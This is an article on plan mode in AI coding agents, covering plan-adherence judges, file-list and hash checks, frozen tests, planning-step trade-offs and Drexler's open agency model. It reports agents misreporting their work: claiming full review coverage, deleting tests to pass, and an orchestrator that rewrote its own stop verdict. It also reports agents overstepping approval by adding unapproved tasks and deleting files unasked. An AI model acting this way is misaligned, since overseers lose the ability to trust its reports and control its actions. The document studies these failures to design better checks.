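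To validate the judges, Jia and colleagues used trajectories from research agents that answered general questions with web searches, in which experts had already marked the errors. The test half had 59 trajectories and 281 errors. Human annotators assigned 65 of the errors to Plan Adherence and only 14 to Plan Quality, so agents erred far more often by departing from their plans than by planning badly. The experts had rated 52 of the 65 as high-impact, a much larger share than for errors overall. The data doesn't include departures that helped, because the experts marked only mistakes.

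The adherence judge found 89% of those 65 errors. Only 52% of its flags matched an error the experts had marked, though Jia and colleagues found on review that the judges also caught real errors the experts had missed. Its scores on a three-level scale agreed with a person's on 86% of the trajectories. Jia and colleagues recommend it for debugging, where a person looks at every flag anyway. A developer who wants to know which of her approved plans the agent followed would find it tiring to use a judge that is wrong about perhaps half its warnings.

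The score has two limits when applied to approved plans. Jia and colleagues didn't score adherence on their 31 coding trajectories because that agent wrote no explicit plan. The score also accepts a plan the agent has revised along the way. That makes sense for finding bugs in an agent, but testing a plan as a forecast has to mean comparing the agent's actions with the original version, which the developer approved.

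### What research on stated reasoning adds

Researchers have spent longer studying a related question, whether the reasons a model gives reflect what drives its answers. A common method plants a hint in the question to sway the answer, then checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. Mayne and colleagues point out that newer models are rarely swayed by such hints, which leaves the tests with little to measure. In their own method, which uses no hints, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model then predicts the first model's verdict on a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

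Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. Readers could already guess most verdicts without explanations, so their predictions improved by only 4 to 11 percentage points. The results held when readers saw the model's step-by-step reasoning instead of the explanation it wrote for users. But 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five reader models. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women and said that it avoided active intervention, but it chose to swerve when the men and women were swapped.

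*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would give up a correct answer under pressure. The predictions had almost no correlation with what the models did (0.04). Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. The models seem to know how AI assistants usually behave but have little knowledge of themselves. This suggests that an agent's plan predicts the standard solution to a task rather than what that particular agent will do.

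The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations had an advantage of only 2 to 4 percentage points over those of other models that had given the same answer. Their models explained decisions they had just made, while Blandfort and Pawar's predicted decisions they hadn't faced yet, which is closer to planning. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests with longer tasks, though, the models saw only the starting point, whereas an agent in plan mode has spent some time reading the code.

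Some of this should also apply to approved plans. Readers can often guess what an agent will do before reading its plan, so a plan can match the outcome without giving them any new information. Some plans will mislead every reader, and Mayne and colleagues' examples contain no visible sign that would identify them.

Plans also differ from the explanations in these experiments. An explanation of one verdict doesn't affect the next, because the model judges each patient afresh. A plan stays in the agent's context, with a note that the user approved it, so it can lead the agent to carry out the steps it lists. That should make it a better predictor. But a plan has to anticipate dozens of steps whose results the agent hasn't seen, while a verdict takes a moment. The settings ended up in a different file because the agent hadn't foreseen a build script, not because its plan was insincere.

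An agent also writes its plan for a reader it has to satisfy, which may give it a reason to misreport. The models Mayne and colleagues studied had no clear reason to do so, and their study leaves open what happens when a model has one. Blandfort and Pawar found that models gave estimates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. An agent's plan might similarly leave out that it will probably reset some counters on the staging server, but nobody has tested this.

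### Long tasks, or training for results

Plans may become better forecasts as tasks get longer. On a short task, the agent can work everything out as it goes, without relying on the plan. Over hundreds of steps, compaction leaves the plan file as the main record of the agent's early decisions, so the agent has to work from it. A user who reads the same file should then know what the agent will do.

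The evidence so far doesn't show this happening. In Oota and colleagues' bug-fixing runs, DeepSeek completed 25.6% of its plans with four or five steps in order and 15.5% of those with six or seven. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) found that agents drift off course more on the harder SWE-bench Pro, where the work takes longer. Some of the decline is expected, though, because a longer plan has more steps to miss. An agent that carries out each step as planned 75% of the time, whatever the plan's length, would complete 24% to 32% of the plans with four or five steps and 13% to 18% of those with six or seven. DeepSeek's results fall inside both ranges, so its steps were about as predictable in longer plans as in shorter ones. That doesn't support the optimistic argument, but it doesn't suggest that predictability gets worse either.

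The argument also assumes that the agent rereads the plan file. Reminders helped Liu and colleagues' agents fix more bugs. A harness that put the plan back into the context at intervals would test the optimistic case more fairly than runs in which the plan gets further and further from the latest messages.

The opposing argument is that training rewards finished tasks, not accurate forecasts. When the agent leaves the plan for a better route, it does its job well but makes the user's forecast wrong. On this view, forecasts are less accurate for longer tasks, which offer more chances to find a better route.

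Training for results might also improve forecasts, because an agent that foresees what a command will do chooses better commands. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that a model trained to predict how computer environments respond began checking its next step in its reasoning before taking it, and that this helped with other tasks. But such a check forecasts only how the computer will respond to the next step. Mayne and colleagues also saw signs, in successive versions of one open model, that explanations became more faithful during the later stages of training, although nobody rewarded faithfulness.

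Agent makers could reward accurate plans during training. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models got better at predicting it in narrow areas. But the training also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before. An agent rewarded for matching its plan might also learn to write plans so vague that almost any work would match them, such as "update the login code and test it". Scoring each plan by how much better a reader can predict the agent's actions with it than without it would remove the incentive to be vague. It wouldn't stop the agent from sticking to a plan it had discovered to be wrong.

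The training argument seems stronger for details such as where the agent reads the limit from, which plans rarely specify and tests rarely check. The long-task argument may hold for the outline of the work, if the harness keeps the plan in the agent's context. A developer can check how well plans predict what her own agent does. Claude Code saves the plan and the transcript on her machine, so she can take ten finished tasks, ask a colleague to predict the changed files from each plan, and count how many predictions match the transcripts.

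## The plan as a limit: checks that run during and after the work

A developer who compares the plan with the transcript afterwards may find that the agent changed three files she never approved, but by then the changes are in her project. To hold the agent to the plan while it works, a person or a program has to compare its actions with the plan and stop the run when they differ. A program can't do much with ordinary prose, but it can check some things that a plan contains or implies, such as file names and the tests the result must pass. The harness can run these checks as hooks, for instance before an edit. *Spec Kit Agents* (2026) adds hooks before and after each stage of a Spec Kit workflow.

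### Checking the list of files

The login plan names four files, and the simplest check needs only that list. Before the work starts, a script calculates a hash, a short code that changes whenever a file's contents do, for every file in the project. After each step, it recalculates the hashes to find every file that has been changed, added or deleted. It stops the run if any of those files isn't named in the plan.

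Suppose the agent decides, while writing the limiter, that a locked account should also lose its open sessions. It edits `auth/session.py`, which handles users who have already logged in. The script finds the change and stops, and the developer can undo it or accept it. Without the check, she might have learned of the change from customers who were logged out when someone else's failed logins locked their accounts.

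A hook that runs before each edit could refuse a change before it reaches the file. But the hook would also have to predict what each shell command will change, which is as hard as it was during planning, so comparing the hashes afterwards is still worthwhile. *Harness Handbook* avoids the problem by giving its executing agent no shell. Products differ in how much they let a team enforce. According to *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code runs security hooks on every write and shell command, while Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro do little or nothing at run time to enforce the permissions in an agent's definition.

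The script that checks changes against the file list can't detect wrong behaviour inside a permitted file. The plan tells the agent to call the limiter before checking the password. If the agent calls it afterwards, an attacker who guesses correctly on the thousandth attempt still gets in, and the script reports no problem because `auth/login.py` is on the list.

Agents do make unwanted changes of this kind. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on filling in missing functions in real projects. The open-source agent smolagents, running GPT-5, altered the function's existing description in 50.5% of runs but never changed an unrelated file. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 altered the description in 2.2% of runs and changed unrelated files in 1.0%. An altered description may be harmless, but a check against a file list would have passed nearly all of these runs.

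A list can also record more about each file than whether the agent may edit it. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (Eun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) labels files as editable, inspect-only, required or protected. If the login plan labels `tests/test_login.py` as required, a script can also detect when the agent skips the test, which it couldn't do from a list of permissions alone.

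The same Codex-based agent ran 40 maintenance tasks in one company's system with and without the labels. With them, unnecessary edits fell from 56 to 22, missing edits fell from 62 to 34, and fully acceptable results rose from 9 to 18. Nothing enforced the labels, so the remaining 22 unnecessary edits went through. Some of the improvement probably came from the agent using the labels to decide where to look, although it also did better with them on the 21 tasks where both runs edited at least one of the same files. Each task ran only once in each condition, so some of the difference could be luck.

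### Checking what the code does

The developer can check behaviour by turning the acceptance criteria into tests. For the Kiro requirement that the service refuse further attempts after five in fifteen minutes, the test makes five attempts and then a sixth. The sixth has to use the correct password. The service refuses wrong passwords anyway, so a test that sends six of them and expects six failures passes even without a limiter.

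The agent could easily write that weaker test, and it would satisfy step 4 of the plan, which only says that a sixth attempt must fail. *Introducing Consort* (Hartman, 2026) cites evidence that agents delete or disable tests to get a passing result, and that their commits introduce mocks more often than people's do. A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a fake counter store that never fails. The developer should at least read the tests herself, and it is better if she or a separate agent writes them before the coding agent begins.

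Where no test exists for the new behaviour, an agent can audit the code against a frozen specification, one that nobody may change during the work. Abenhaïm (2026), in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, reports one such job on his own product, a coding agent with 717,725 lines of code. Closing a session's panel used to stop the agent, and he wanted it to keep running so that the user could return to it by reopening the panel.

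The agent wrote a specification and then compared it with the existing code in 14 separate sessions, correcting the specification until a pass found no defects. Abenhaïm froze the specification and the agent implemented it. In 17 more sessions, the agent compared the new code with the frozen specification and corrected the deviations until two passes in a row found none. Across the 31 passes, it corrected 201 defects before anyone ran the program, about 85 in the specification and 116 in the code. Abenhaïm saw no bugs on the first run or in about thirty later sessions. The job took three days and cost $2,430.

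This is a single case, and Abenhaïm's company distributes the agent. The total of 201 defects is partly an estimate, because he lost the correction lists for five of the passes and assumed five defects for each. The count also depends on what the model reported as a defect, which varied from pass to pass. After five passes with three or four corrections each, the fifteenth pass made ten. So a short list of findings doesn't show that the code is nearly right, and two empty passes are weaker evidence of correctness than they seem.

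This kind of audit also can't find problems the specification doesn't cover. If the login specification doesn't mention administrators, seventeen passes won't reveal that an attacker can lock them out.

### Why the agent can't vouch for itself

The easiest check is to ask the agent whether it kept to the plan. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such answers can be trusted. The researchers gave twelve models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. They used the tool calls to work out which files each agent had seen. The test was lenient, because an agent was counted as having covered a whole file if it saw one line that appeared in no other file.

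In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs by Smyth and colleagues, the agent didn't cover every file. Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, with 52.8% claiming full coverage and 27.5% not mentioning the gap. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that covered every file. More capable models didn't report incomplete work any more accurately.

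These rates apply to demanding review jobs that Smyth and colleagues designed to strain thoroughness and adjusted mainly by testing on Claude Opus. They did not ask the agents whether they had kept to a plan. Still, "I changed only the four files" is the same kind of statement as "I reviewed every file", and an agent can write either without doing the work.

Delegating the work to helper agents doesn't solve this. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate, coverage improved, but when a review was still incomplete, each model failed to disclose it between 83% and 100% of the time.

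### An agent that ran its own checks

The workflow that Abdo and Brom run on Claude Code has most of the checks described so far, but the agent carries out nearly all of them itself. Work passes through six stages (decision record, specification, plan, tasks, execution and archiving), and the user must approve each stage's document before the next starts. A reviewer agent with read-only tools checks each document for a fixed list of defects.

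During execution, the main agent (the orchestrator) gives each task to a new executor agent that sees only that task and its list of permitted files. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator lists the path, size and modification time of every file in the project's output folder and compares this with a list from the start of the round. The orchestrator must stop if it finds a change that no completed task declared.

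Abdo and Brom analysed nine features in seven projects from September and October 2026. The work included a Fortran solver, several Python programs, books and the paper itself. The agents, nearly always running Claude Opus 5, completed 288 of 581 planned tasks. The orchestrator flagged 11 of its 247 block checks:

| Source of the undeclared change | Flagged checks | What the orchestrator did |
| --- | --- | --- |
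| A cloud-sync program | 6 | Stopped at three; recorded two as external; deleted the files without asking in one |
| The orchestrator, usually at the authors' request | 3 | Carried on each time |
| A verification command that rebuilt files | 1 | Carried on |
| A syntax check the executor chose to run | 1 | Stopped |

The check stopped the work four times, but only once because an agent had gone beyond its list. That time, the executor had left some harmless cache files behind.

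When the orchestrator had discretion, it mostly continued. In one project, it logged a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to "yes, continued". The script edited the wrong row, so the stop stayed in the log, but the orchestrator still went on to the next block. In other projects, it recorded a clean result after changing files outside any task, or made a new starting list that included such changes. Eleven is therefore an undercount, and Abdo and Brom don't give a full figure because it would depend on one coder's judgement of what counts as undeclared.

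The orchestrator also bypassed the user's approval. While revising a book, it asked the book's authors whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. They answered with a request to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The orchestrator took this as consent to the replacement and added four tasks to the task list they had approved. The reviewer reported that nobody had approved the new tasks. Within two minutes, the orchestrator edited the tasks and sent them to executors without asking the authors.

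When the authors objected and ordered the original figures restored, the check flagged the restoration. It had never flagged the replacement, presumably because the new tasks declared the files they changed. A file list doesn't limit an agent that can extend the list and then treat the extension as approved.

The executor kept to its files much better. According to the log, it left only one undeclared change in the output folder, although it also deleted temporary folders without the required confirmation and rewrote code that nobody had asked it to touch. Abdo and Brom had no comparison group without a file list in each task, so their study can't show whether the lists helped or what any of the other controls prevented.

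Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and are its only users. Claude Code wrote most of the logs and also classified the causes of the flagged changes, with no second human coder. The saved file lists cover only whole rounds, so nobody can redo the 247 block checks. If the orchestrator missed or misreported a change, the same kind of model may have repeated the mistake in the analysis. But most of these weaknesses would tend to hide failures, and the orchestrator's own log still records it overriding the rule.

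### Controls the agent can't edit

Hartman, an engineer at Databricks, compares five frameworks for agent-written code, including his own, by what the agent can ignore in each. He distinguishes three modes of enforcement.

Persuasion means stating the rules in the prompt. His example is superpowers, a set of instructions for coding agents that strictly requires writing tests before code but leaves the model free to edit the tests. Front-loaded structure puts the effort into a strong specification and plan, then largely relies on the agent to follow them. He puts Spec Kit in this category because its tests are optional and no code stops the agent from diverging once it starts. The strictest mode constrains the agent with controls it can't edit.

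Instruction-level enforcement relies on persuasion, while harness-level enforcement uses controls the agent can't edit. Structure added before coding gives the agent better text to start from, but that text is still an instruction while the agent codes. Abdo and Brom classify their own workflow as persuasion, except for the reviewer's restriction to read-only tools, which Claude Code enforces.

Hartman's framework, Consort, is an example of the strictest mode. An ordinary program moves the work from one step to the next, so a model can't forget or skip one. A person approves the specification and the list of tests, and the program freezes both and checks them for changes. Separate agents handle the tests and the code. Consort records success only when the tests pass on a fresh copy of the real database, whatever the coding agent reports. On the login task, this would expose a limiter that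 works with a fake counter store but fails with the real one. Consort would also have prevented the orchestrator's attempt to rewrite its verdict, because the model doesn't keep the record.

Locking can also preserve a bad test. If the person who approves the list misses the mistake in the version with six wrong passwords, Consort will stop agents from changing that test, even an agent that notices the mistake. Hartman hypothesizes that his controls lead to better software and has described an experiment to test this, but he hasn't run it. He also concedes that the machinery is too heavy for a throwaway prototype.

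### When the limit is wrong

A strict limit works well only if the plan lists everything the work will need. Abenhaïm's specification covered 110 files in its first draft and 160 after 14 rounds of correction, but the finished change touched 189. At least 29 files were undeclared, so a rule that stopped on every undeclared file would have interrupted the job repeatedly.

*Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) presents a system that refuses undeclared edits. Its original purpose was to keep agents working on the same project at the same time from interfering with each other. Before writing code, each agent declares which files, or parts of files, it will change. It can also declare parts it might need to change. When the agent first tries to edit one of these possible parts, an ordinary program checks for conflicts with the other agents' declarations and grants or refuses permission. The program can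 refuse only edits that pass through it, so an agent that can write files directly can get around it.

In a trial with six pairs of tasks, the system granted seven such requests and stopped two runs for undeclared changes. Nikolaev's larger follow-up used 30 pairs, each run three times, with DeepSeek models writing the declarations and the code. The program stopped 46 of the 90 runs because of an undeclared edit. In 45 of these, the agent had declared the file but not the part it tried to change, and in 15 the edit was within ten lines of the declared part. The success rate was 22.2%, about the same as the 23.3% for agents working in parallel with no controls.

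A more cautious version reserved, from the start, everything the agents had declared, and 50.0% of its runs succeeded. But it made the agents take turns in 87 of 90 runs, and always taking turns gave the same 50.0% success rate. The benefit came from keeping the agents apart, and the study doesn't show that declared limits help a single agent.

Nikolaev concludes that the system needs a way to amend a declaration during the work. Eun and colleagues identify the same problem and leave open whether an agent that finds its boundary wrong should obey it, challenge it or revise it. Abdo and Brom's workflow had no amendment rule either, so when they made requests mid-round, the orchestrator's work on them showed up as undeclared. They suggest an amendment task that the user approves and the check would then treat as expected, but they haven't tested it.

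Consort allows the specification and tests to change in two limited ways. The specification stays frozen during each unit of work, and a person can approve changes to it before the next. If a later requirement replaces an earlier one, a designated step may rewrite the affected tests but no others. When the developer raises the login limit from five to ten, the test that checks that the sixth attempt fails has to change, and this step could rewrite it.

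Whoever designs the channel has to decide who can approve an amendment. If the agent can, the limit is only as strong as the agent's judgement, as the replaced figures showed. If the user has to, the software should show her the proposed change and record her answer, so that the agent never has to interpret an ambiguous sentence. In the version of the login task that ended with six changed files, she would have been interrupted three times, for the table that stores the counters, the mobile login and a new test file. She would want to make the first two decisions herself, and she could avoid the third interruption by allowing any new file in the tests folder from the start.

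False alarms also use up the user's attention. More than half of the changes that Abdo and Brom's orchestrator flagged came from a cloud sync program that had created temporary files or altered modification times. Comparing hashes would remove the alarms about modification times, and the user could list the programs known to write to the folder. Abdo and Brom propose both measures but have not tested them. Exempting a program also creates a gap, because the check has to distinguish the program's files from files the agent wrote under similar names. It is safer to keep the sync program and the build output out of the folder while the agent is working.

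## Whether a separate planning step is still worth having

Checks like these need a plan to check against, but some coding agents don't have a separate planning step. Ronacher mentions in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* that Amp, a commercial coding agent, was removing its plan mode in December 2025, and that Pi, another agent he uses, has none. Google, by contrast, turned plan mode on for all Gemini CLI users three months later. Kipruto and colleagues explain how users who already have their own way of planning can turn it off.

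The dispute is narrower than these choices suggest, because Ronacher plans a lot. He has the agent ask him questions, answers them in a text editor, and goes through several versions of a Markdown file before the agent starts work. He just doesn't see why he should switch the interface to another mode for something he can ask for in a sentence.

### Models that plan by themselves

The case for dropping the planning step is that training on whole tasks already teaches a model to read before it edits and to test afterwards. Two of the models that Liu and colleagues tested mostly did this without a plan.

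Amp's announcements follow this reasoning. Amp (2026) removed the agent's to-do list on 12 January, and on 28 January added a "deep" mode that thinks for longer, "plans more, and needs you less". The agent still plans, but the user has no plan to approve. In February, Amp said in *The Coding Agent Is Dead* that it was time to see what agents can do without supervision. When Amp rebuilt its command-line program in May, it made new messages wait until the agent has finished, saying that current models work longer and need fewer interruptions.

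These product decisions don't show that users got better software. Amp itself warned in April that Claude Opus 4.7 solves harder problems but gives weaker results when the prompt is vague. If that is typical of stronger models, users will have to say more clearly what they want, and a planning step is one way to get them to do it.

Cherny, who created Claude Code, also predicted the end of plan mode, saying on the podcast *The Light Cone* that it "probably has a limited lifespan". A figure of perhaps a month came up in the conversation. The quotation comes from an automatic transcript, Versolexis' *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*, and the newsletter Product Tapas dates the episode to 17 February 2026. Cherny wrote the mode in about half an hour one Sunday night, after seeing users ask Claude to plan something without coding yet. By his account, it only adds a sentence to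 the prompt asking the model not to code, which users could type themselves. He takes the same view of most software built around a model, which he thinks might improve results by 10% or 20% until the next model makes it unnecessary.

Yet Cherny also said that he starts about 80% of his sessions in plan mode. Claude Code still had the mode well over half a year later, and Anthropic was still fixing bugs in it in August. Anthropic's undated lesson *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* teaches engineers to begin their sessions there, but Claude Code now starts most individual and team users in auto mode. Cherny admitted on the podcast that he had once predicted the terminal would last only three months. His missed date for the end of plan mode doesn't refute his reasoning, since a company may keep a popular feature after the model no longer needs it.

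### Whether plain words do as well

Ronacher found that plan mode leaves Claude Code's system prompt unchanged and adds a fairly short text, which a user could save as a command and paste in. In limited testing, he saw little difference in how the agent used its tools inside and outside the mode, though he says his own way of prompting may be the reason. Similarly, a user in the Cursor forum thread *Boosting Productivity with Cursor's New "Plan" Mode* had already set up a custom mode that researched the code, asked questions and wrote a list of actions, and he thought the official version had merely replaced it.

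In the forum thread *Is "Plan Mode" removed from the IDE?*, two users of Antigravity, Google's code editor, describe problems with not having a button for planning. One complains that asking the agent to plan first doesn't always work. The other wants to stop the agent from sometimes writing a plan unasked, because he supplies his own detailed plan and fears the agent will drift from it. A few forum posts can't show how often either problem happens, but both users wanted to decide when the agent plans, and a typed request leaves that decision to the model.

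Cherny's one added sentence also can't block edits, which the permission check now does in most sessions. Ronacher gives his agent every permission, so he would lose little by typing the request instead, but a developer who relies on the block would lose that protection.

### What the user gets out of it

Defenders of a separate planning step mostly cite its benefits to the user. GitHub and Cursor, which both sell coding tools, argue for it in their launch posts without giving figures. In *How I Use Claude Code*, Tane (2026) reports that after about nine months with the product he never lets it write code until he has reviewed and approved a written plan. He calls separating planning from coding the most important thing he does, because it prevents wasted effort and keeps him in control. The user who opened the *Boosting Productivity with Cursor's New "Plan" Mode* thread estimated during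 the beta, without measuring, that his efficiency had at least doubled. He says he no longer has to write exhaustive instructions and can give the finished plan to a cheaper model.

The strongest argument for a separate planning step is that it shows people what they haven't decided. One developer told Agarwal and colleagues that he reads the agent's draft and asks himself whether it is what he wants. Another said that writing a specification clarifies the objective "even to yourself". A better model doesn't make planning unnecessary. It may work out from the code where the login counters belong, but it can't discover whether administrators should be exempt if the developer has never considered the question.

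Discussing a plan doesn't always raise such questions, however. In *Plan Mode Is A Trap*, Kellogg (2026) describes giving 10 to 15 job candidates the same programming exercise and letting them use any AI tools. The longer they spent planning, the longer and more complex the implementation became, a correlation he calls almost perfect. He suspects that user and agent talk each other into elaborate designs. The candidates often got stuck on technologies when they should have been explaining who would use the app and what tends to go wrong. In the login task, the equivalent would be spending twenty minutes comparing databases without mentioning administrators.

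Kellogg had no comparison group, and unsure candidates may have planned longer and done worse work. He also says the fault isn't inherent in plan mode. He recommends first telling the agent about the users and the known problems, which is itself a form of planning.

A separate planning step should be more valuable for longer tasks. If a run takes two minutes, the developer can check the result and retry, but a wrong assumption at the start of a three-hour run can waste all three hours. Cherny said that he used to have to watch Claude after approving a plan, but that with Opus 4.5 and 4.6 he only has to pay attention before approval. According to Anthropic's lesson, users will likewise review fewer individual actions and more documents as sessions get longer. Amp also observes that agents work longer unattended, but concludes that they need less supervision. Whether Amp is right depends on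 how often long runs fail because the agent lacked information that only the user had.

The lesson also recommends using the plan after approval. It advises the engineer to revise the plan until a colleague who never saw the conversation could do the work from it, then save it with the code so that a reviewer can compare the two. Anthropic suggests measuring how often the final changes match the saved plan. But it also tells engineers to update the plan whenever the work departs from it, so a team that does both will score well even if the agent often changes course.

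### Results with and without the step

*Spec Kit Agents*, by Pardis Taghavi and Santosh Bhavani, has the most direct comparison on a 2026 model. They had Claude Code, running MiniMax-M2.5, carry out 32 feature requests for five open-source projects in four ways each, for 128 runs. In one version, the agent went straight to the code. In another, it first wrote a specification, a plan and a task list, as Spec Kit prescribes. The other two versions added hooks that inspect the project before each stage and check the result after it. Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the code from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness, style and maintainability.

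These are the average grades without the hooks:

| Project | Straight to code | Specification, plan and tasks first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FastAPI | 3.21 | 3.10 |
| Airflow | 3.75 | 3.35 |
| Dexter | 3.65 | 3.90 |
| Plausible Analytics | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Strapi | 3.25 | 3.61 |
| All | 3.46 | 3.51 |

The documents raised the grade in three projects and lowered it in two, for an overall gain of 0.05. Taghavi and Bhavani report no significance test for this difference, which is small enough that it could easily be chance. The hooks raised the full workflow's grade from 3.51 to 3.66, a statistically significant gain. But in a blind comparison of pull requests from the versions with and without hooks, people cast 19 of 60 votes for the version without hooks, 8 for the version with them, and 33 for a tie. The votes cover only six tasks, but they give little reason to trust the grading model on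 a difference of 0.05.

The software approved every plan automatically, so no person could correct a wrong assumption or discover a preference while reading the plan. The experiment tested whether writing the documents helps the model, and found almost no benefit. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested did fix fewer bugs without a plan, but they ran on older or smaller models.

Hill's 2026 working paper on whether spec-driven development reduces defects is much larger, covering 88,052 pull requests from 119 open-source projects. But as Agarwal and colleagues explain, it identifies spec-driven work by signs in the pull request, such as a linked issue, a reference to a design document, or structured requirements. A developer can link an issue after writing the code, and the issue may contain only "login broken". Someone who approved a careful plan in Claude Code could leave no such sign,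 because the plan file is in her home directory. Teams that document their pull requests well may also be more careful in other ways. A difference in defects, in either direction, would be weak evidence of whether an approved plan helps an agent.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) repeats a report that Spec Kit cut the time needed to produce requirements, designs and test plans from about 12 hours to about 15 minutes of human steering, plus the agent's running time. The paper calls this figure preliminary and notes that nobody has validated it independently. The figure covers only preparation and compares writing the documents by hand with having an agent write them, so it can't show that a team does better with them than without them.

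### Tokens, minutes and attention

Planning first takes more tokens and time at the start. Agarwal and colleagues quote a team on Reddit that found spec-driven runs used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team couldn't prove the code was better. One interviewee objected that 80% of his tokens went into making the plan. Another said planning reduced his rework but not his bill.

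In Taghavi and Bhavani's experiment, completed runs averaged 14.4 minutes when the agent went straight to the code, 24.0 with the documents, and 37.2 with the documents and hooks. The direct runs had a 40-minute limit and the others had 90 minutes, so Taghavi and Bhavani don't compare the two groups, and the ratio between their times is only approximate.

For a rough calculation, suppose the developer throws away each bad result and starts again, and that each attempt succeeds with the same probability p. Going straight to code then takes 1 ÷ p attempts on average, or 14.4 ÷ p minutes of the agent's time. Planning would take 24.0 minutes even if it always succeeded, so direct prompting is faster whenever p is above 14.4 ÷ 24.0 = 0.6. Planning also uses twice the tokens, so it can save tokens only if direct attempts fail more than half the time. Correcting a bad result usually takes less time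 and fewer tokens than starting again, which weakens the case for planning further.

The answer is different for the developer's time. Suppose she needs 2 minutes to read a plan and 20 to review the code. If 80% of attempts without a plan succeed, she spends an average of 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25 minutes per successful change. With a plan, she spends 22 minutes per attempt, so she saves time if more than 88% of planned attempts succeed. The review times are invented, but if a plan is much quicker to review than code, a small improvement in the success rate is enough to save her time. Making up for the agent's extra work takes a large improvement.

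Better models weaken both cases. With these numbers, once direct attempts succeed more than 91% of the time, even a perfect plan takes more of the developer's time than it saves. Planning might still be worthwhile for a task where one failure would be serious, such as changing how customers log in.

### Where the two sides part

During the podcast, co-host Jared Friedman asked Cherny whether users would still need to think through exactly what they want, even if the model no longer went off in the wrong direction. In the Versolexis transcript, Cherny answers by describing how much better Claude has become at making a plan and keeping to it, but doesn't say whether users would still need to do that thinking.

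The two sides disagree on this premise. If the plan's purpose is to keep the model on course, training can make it unnecessary, and the small gain in the Spec Kit experiment suggests that much of this has already happened. If its purpose is to help the user work out what she wants and catch misunderstandings, a stronger model can ask better questions, but the user still has to answer them. Ronacher still does this with the agent, just without a separate plan mode. Amp says it aims for agents that work without supervision, which could remove this step unless the agent stops to ask when it should.

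The practitioners whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed couldn't separate the benefit of specifications from that of better models, and one put the gains down largely to the models. Agarwal and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate them, with three versions of the same tasks, repeated across model versions:

| Version | What the developer does | What the agent receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
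| Given | Writes a specification | The specification |
| Withheld | Writes a specification | Only an ordinary request |
| None | Writes no specification | Only an ordinary request |

The gap between "given" and "withheld" measures how much the text helps the agent. The gap between "withheld" and "none" measures how much writing the text helps the developer, who may phrase her request better after thinking it through. If training teaches models to do the planning step themselves, the first gap should shrink with each new model, while the second should stay about the same.

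Testing a plan mode would need one more comparison, because the agent writes the plan and the user only reviews it. Half the developers could read and correct the agent's plan, and the software could approve it unread for the other half, as in the Spec Kit experiment. The tasks should range from a few minutes of agent work to several hours, to test whether the step matters more as runs get longer.

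Scoring the results would be harder than running the experiment. Tests written in advance can check the requirements the developer already had, but they miss any preference she discovered while planning. She would have to use the finished software for a while and then list what she would change, and the experimenters would have to count how many of those changes the agent could have prevented by asking a question before it started coding.

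## Plan approval compared with the open agency model

A planning step might be worth keeping even if it never improved the code, because it lets the developer decide whether the agent should do what it proposes. Eric Drexler, writing at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, described a much fuller division of control for future AI systems that handle large and consequential jobs. Comparing an ordinary plan mode with his proposal shows how much of that division it provides.

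### Drexler's proposal

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected that studies of very capable AI usually picture it as a mind pursuing goals, an idea that came from idealised models of human decision-makers. He preferred to think of AI systems as products that people develop to perform tasks. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler turned this into a structure for language models, which he contrasts with a single agent that both plans and acts:

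| | Single agent | Open agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goals | Inside the agent, and may include gaining power | Given as prompts to several models |
| Plans | Inside the agent, possibly unreadable | Several written proposals, which people choose among with help from independent critics |
| Actions | Whatever the agent thinks will achieve its goals | Small steps by various agents, within set budgets and schedules |
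| Control | People face one powerful, possibly deceptive agent | Independent monitors check results, and plans change accordingly |

For the login limit, an open agency might ask three models for a plan. One proposes a database table for the counters, another a shared cache, and the third a picture puzzle on the login page. A critic reads the code and points out that two of the plans miss the mobile login. The developer picks the database table and has the mobile login added to that plan. One agent creates the table and another edits the login routes, each with only the access its step needs. A monitor compares every result with the plan before the next step starts.

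Drexler assumes that these systems usually do roughly what people intend, not that any of them is fully trustworthy. The structure is supposed to make their failures less serious. A bad proposal does no harm if someone discards it, and most proposals are discarded. The plan has to be explicit because a different system must act on it, and Drexler would reject poorly explained plans. An executor with a small task and a fixed budget has little room to pursue anything else. People also keep directing the work, whereas with a single dominant agent they might get only one chance to set its goals.

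Drexler doesn't recommend the open agency model for every job. A single agent may be efficient and unproblematic for a task like driving a car, which one person does with quick decisions. The model fits best where people would need to coordinate several skills over time, as in building a factory or developing a drug. A coding task like adding a login limit is closer to driving. But Drexler also gives the modest example of travel planning, in which an AI proposes options, a person chooses, and the bounded task is to make the reservations. He thinks people often use AI this way already, and that the pattern scales.

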